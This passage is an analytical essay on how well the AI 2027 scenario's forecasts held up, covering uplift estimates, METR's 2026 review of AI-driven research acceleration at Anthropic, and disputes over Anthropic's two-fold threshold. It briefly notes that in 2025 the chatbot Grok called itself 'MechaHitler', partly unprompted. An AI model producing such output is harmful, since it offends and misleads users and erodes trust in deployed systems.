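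A similar problem made one of the scenario's most important measures look much worse. AI "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes research on AI software, received a pace of 17%. Since writing the scenario, the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. Their new estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

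Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in nine months, but the forecasters later conclude that it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Uplift grew by the predicted amount but only reached the scenario's starting point, so the pace measured against the original timetable is zero. Kokotajlo has made this point in reply to a critic who took the 17% as a sign that the core of the forecast was failing. The critic still had some reason for concern, because AI will take longer to transform research if uplift starts from a lower level.

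The same people chose the predictions, estimated a quantity that nobody could observe directly, decided how to average the results and wrote the verdicts. Such self-grading doesn't always favor the forecaster, as the harsh grade for uplift shows. The graders published their spreadsheet, so others can redo the averages but can't use it to determine how much AI sped up research in 2025.

### Judging the descriptions

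For claims without numbers, the graders quoted passages from the scenario and wrote a short verdict after each. They concluded that most of these predictions were on pace. In the scenario, AI agents for everyday computer tasks struggle to become widely used in mid-2025, which is what happened. Coding agents in the scenario also take instructions through Slack or Teams and make substantial changes on their own. The graders gave themselves credit for the spirit of this prediction but conceded that not much of the work went through Slack or Teams.

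Some of the correct predictions were easy. The graders acknowledge that a long passage about how companies train AI to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out. They also admit that one prediction was clearly wrong. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders estimate the real lead at zero to two months. One reader complained that they hadn't named the leading company, and thought no company was ahead overall because each was better at different things.

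Other verdicts depend on what a word means. The scenario said that developers would update their models "frequently", and the graders thought the increasing pace of releases fit. The same reader had pictured a model that learned from new text every day or week, and gave this prediction a B or B minus. The scenario also predicted no more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excluded behavior that users had deliberately prompted, but Grok's behavior was partly prompted and partly spontaneous, so the graders left the question open.

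### Other people's grades

An earlier check by an outsider was more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, found that almost every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about one month behind. In a test of only a few months, a one-month delay is a larger slowdown than it may sound. A reply in the discussion calculated that if four months of predicted progress had taken five, the events of January 2027 would slip to about June. But nearly six months passed between April 3 and late September. If the predictions were due at the start of August, progress was at about 70% of the predicted pace, close to the project's own result. If they were due at the end of August, it was at about 83%.

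In more recent figures, revenue is ahead of the scenario, but the length of tasks public models can complete is behind. The scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year at the end of 2026, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was already about $81 billion in October. A central trajectory at the scenario's speed has AI completing tasks of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate. Even if that doubled every 3.6 months, it wouldn't reach 120 hours until about July 2027, and an 80% success rate is harder to reach than 50%. Naam argues that the scenario overestimates AI even more on real research work inside companies, and that the gap is growing.

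Another reader raised the more basic objection that *AI 2027* contains two forecasts. In the first, AI improves in familiar ways until early 2027, and in the second, it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. All the grades so far are for the first forecast, which could be entirely right even if the second is wrong.

Dividing the scenario's takeoff by 0.65 assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will also slow it, by the same proportion, once AI does the research. But the speed of takeoff can depend heavily on whether ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI research now moves at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months and the third three months, so all further doublings would fit within two years. If ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes twice as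 much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year. The pace up to now is the same in both cases.

### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR provided some evidence about the loop. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

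The main public evidence was Anthropic's benchmark index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. To find the cause, METR checked whether the company had started to increase its training compute faster, and was confident that this did not explain the change. It also interviewed staff and looked at surveys. Attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

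This matches the figure used by Lifland and colleagues, who reckon that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It surprised them, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. This forecast can be scored like any other. If the estimate is right, a rival who had given that outcome a 20% chance would score at least log₂(0.20/0.04), or 2.3 bits, more than the model.

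But that condition is far from certain. At the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up due to AI would be only 1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. It is therefore possible, within METR's range, that Greenblatt was right and nothing very surprising happened.

The project then used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

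| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
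| Keep only the runs of the project's model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The results are fairly close together, but they support one another less than five independent forecasts would, because they rely heavily on evidence from a single company. The method in the last row also has a weakness. When a model has given an observation less than a 4% chance, the world may be on one of the model's rare fast paths, or the model may be wrong, in which case those paths may be a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

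Mowshowitz, who had expected rapid acceleration, reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what AI companies had been saying.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report was "missing too much". It also says that METR relies on the company's cooperation, which worries some critics.

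### Three meanings of "speed-up"

"Speed-up" can mean how much faster engineers write code, how much faster a company improves its software, or how much faster its AI improves overall, and these numbers can differ greatly. A programmer who works twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, so doubling coding speed less than doubles the pace of software research.

Overall progress also depends on computing power. Suppose half of overall progress normally comes from better software and half from more computing power, which AI doesn't affect. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. In *AI 2027*, software research goes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which would make overall progress only 1.45 times as fast under the same assumption. So a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress can put events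 ahead of the scenario, even though 1.7 is smaller than the scenario's 1.9 for software research.

Speed-ups reported by staff are the easiest evidence to collect but also the least reliable. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a randomized trial, METR found that experienced developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025.

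Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead nevertheless consider coding uplift their best way of forecasting an Automated Coder. Nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, they estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double. If uplift is 2 and (uplift − 1) doubles every six months, uplift will be 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 9 after 18 months. The forecaster must still decide how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

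### A threshold of two

Anthropic defines its own milestone directly by acceleration. Under its safety policy, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the milestone is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

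A clear numerical threshold did not prevent a dispute over whether Anthropic had met it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. In early November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

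Part of the disagreement is about measurement, since the data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The rest is about wording. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 is too small if AI must account for the full doubling, but METR's central estimate is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling. The policy also refers to the fastest rate before AI helped much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when engineers were already using AI.

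Davidson's work focuses more on what happens after such a threshold. The November update cites his toy model of a software-only singularity, in which better AI software speeds up software research enough to keep progress accelerating without more hardware. If that happens, the model predicts superintelligence in about a year. Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating in this way. In the earlier calculation, the pace had doubled once in both cases, but only one led to an explosion. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure whether the next doubling takes less time than the last.

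### What the definitions leave open

The project's milestones settle some arguments about terms. A chatbot that writes decent essays doesn't count as an "Automated Coder," and adopting a less demanding definition of AGI doesn't lengthen the interval from Automated Coder to superintelligence.

But no company will ever have to choose between all its engineers and all its AI. Suppose a company's AI alone could do 110 units of coding work, its engineers alone could do 100, and together they do 300. If forced to choose, the company would keep the AI, so an Automated Coder exists. In practice it keeps both, so no visible event marks the day the AI's output passes 100. Even Howard's clairvoyant, who has read every future newspaper, might not be able to date it. A judge would have to ask managers what they would do, and their answer could depend on the price of AI or on how much their engineers had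 forgotten about working without it.

The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher has the same problem and also uses the phrase "the best human researchers in the world", so grading depends on how many of these researchers there are and how much computing power they get. A hundred thousand copies of an AI with ordinary research taste might accomplish more than 50 brilliant people, even if no single copy could match any of them. One grader would then count the milestone as reached, while another would say that AI still lacked the ability that mattered most. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, people would have to agree on who the top experts are in every field and how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

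An AI company could test for an Automated Coder more directly. It could give similar software projects to engineers without AI and to AI without engineers for a month, then have specialists compare the results without knowing who produced them. The company would lose some of its engineers' output that month, but outsiders could check the resulting date for the milestone.
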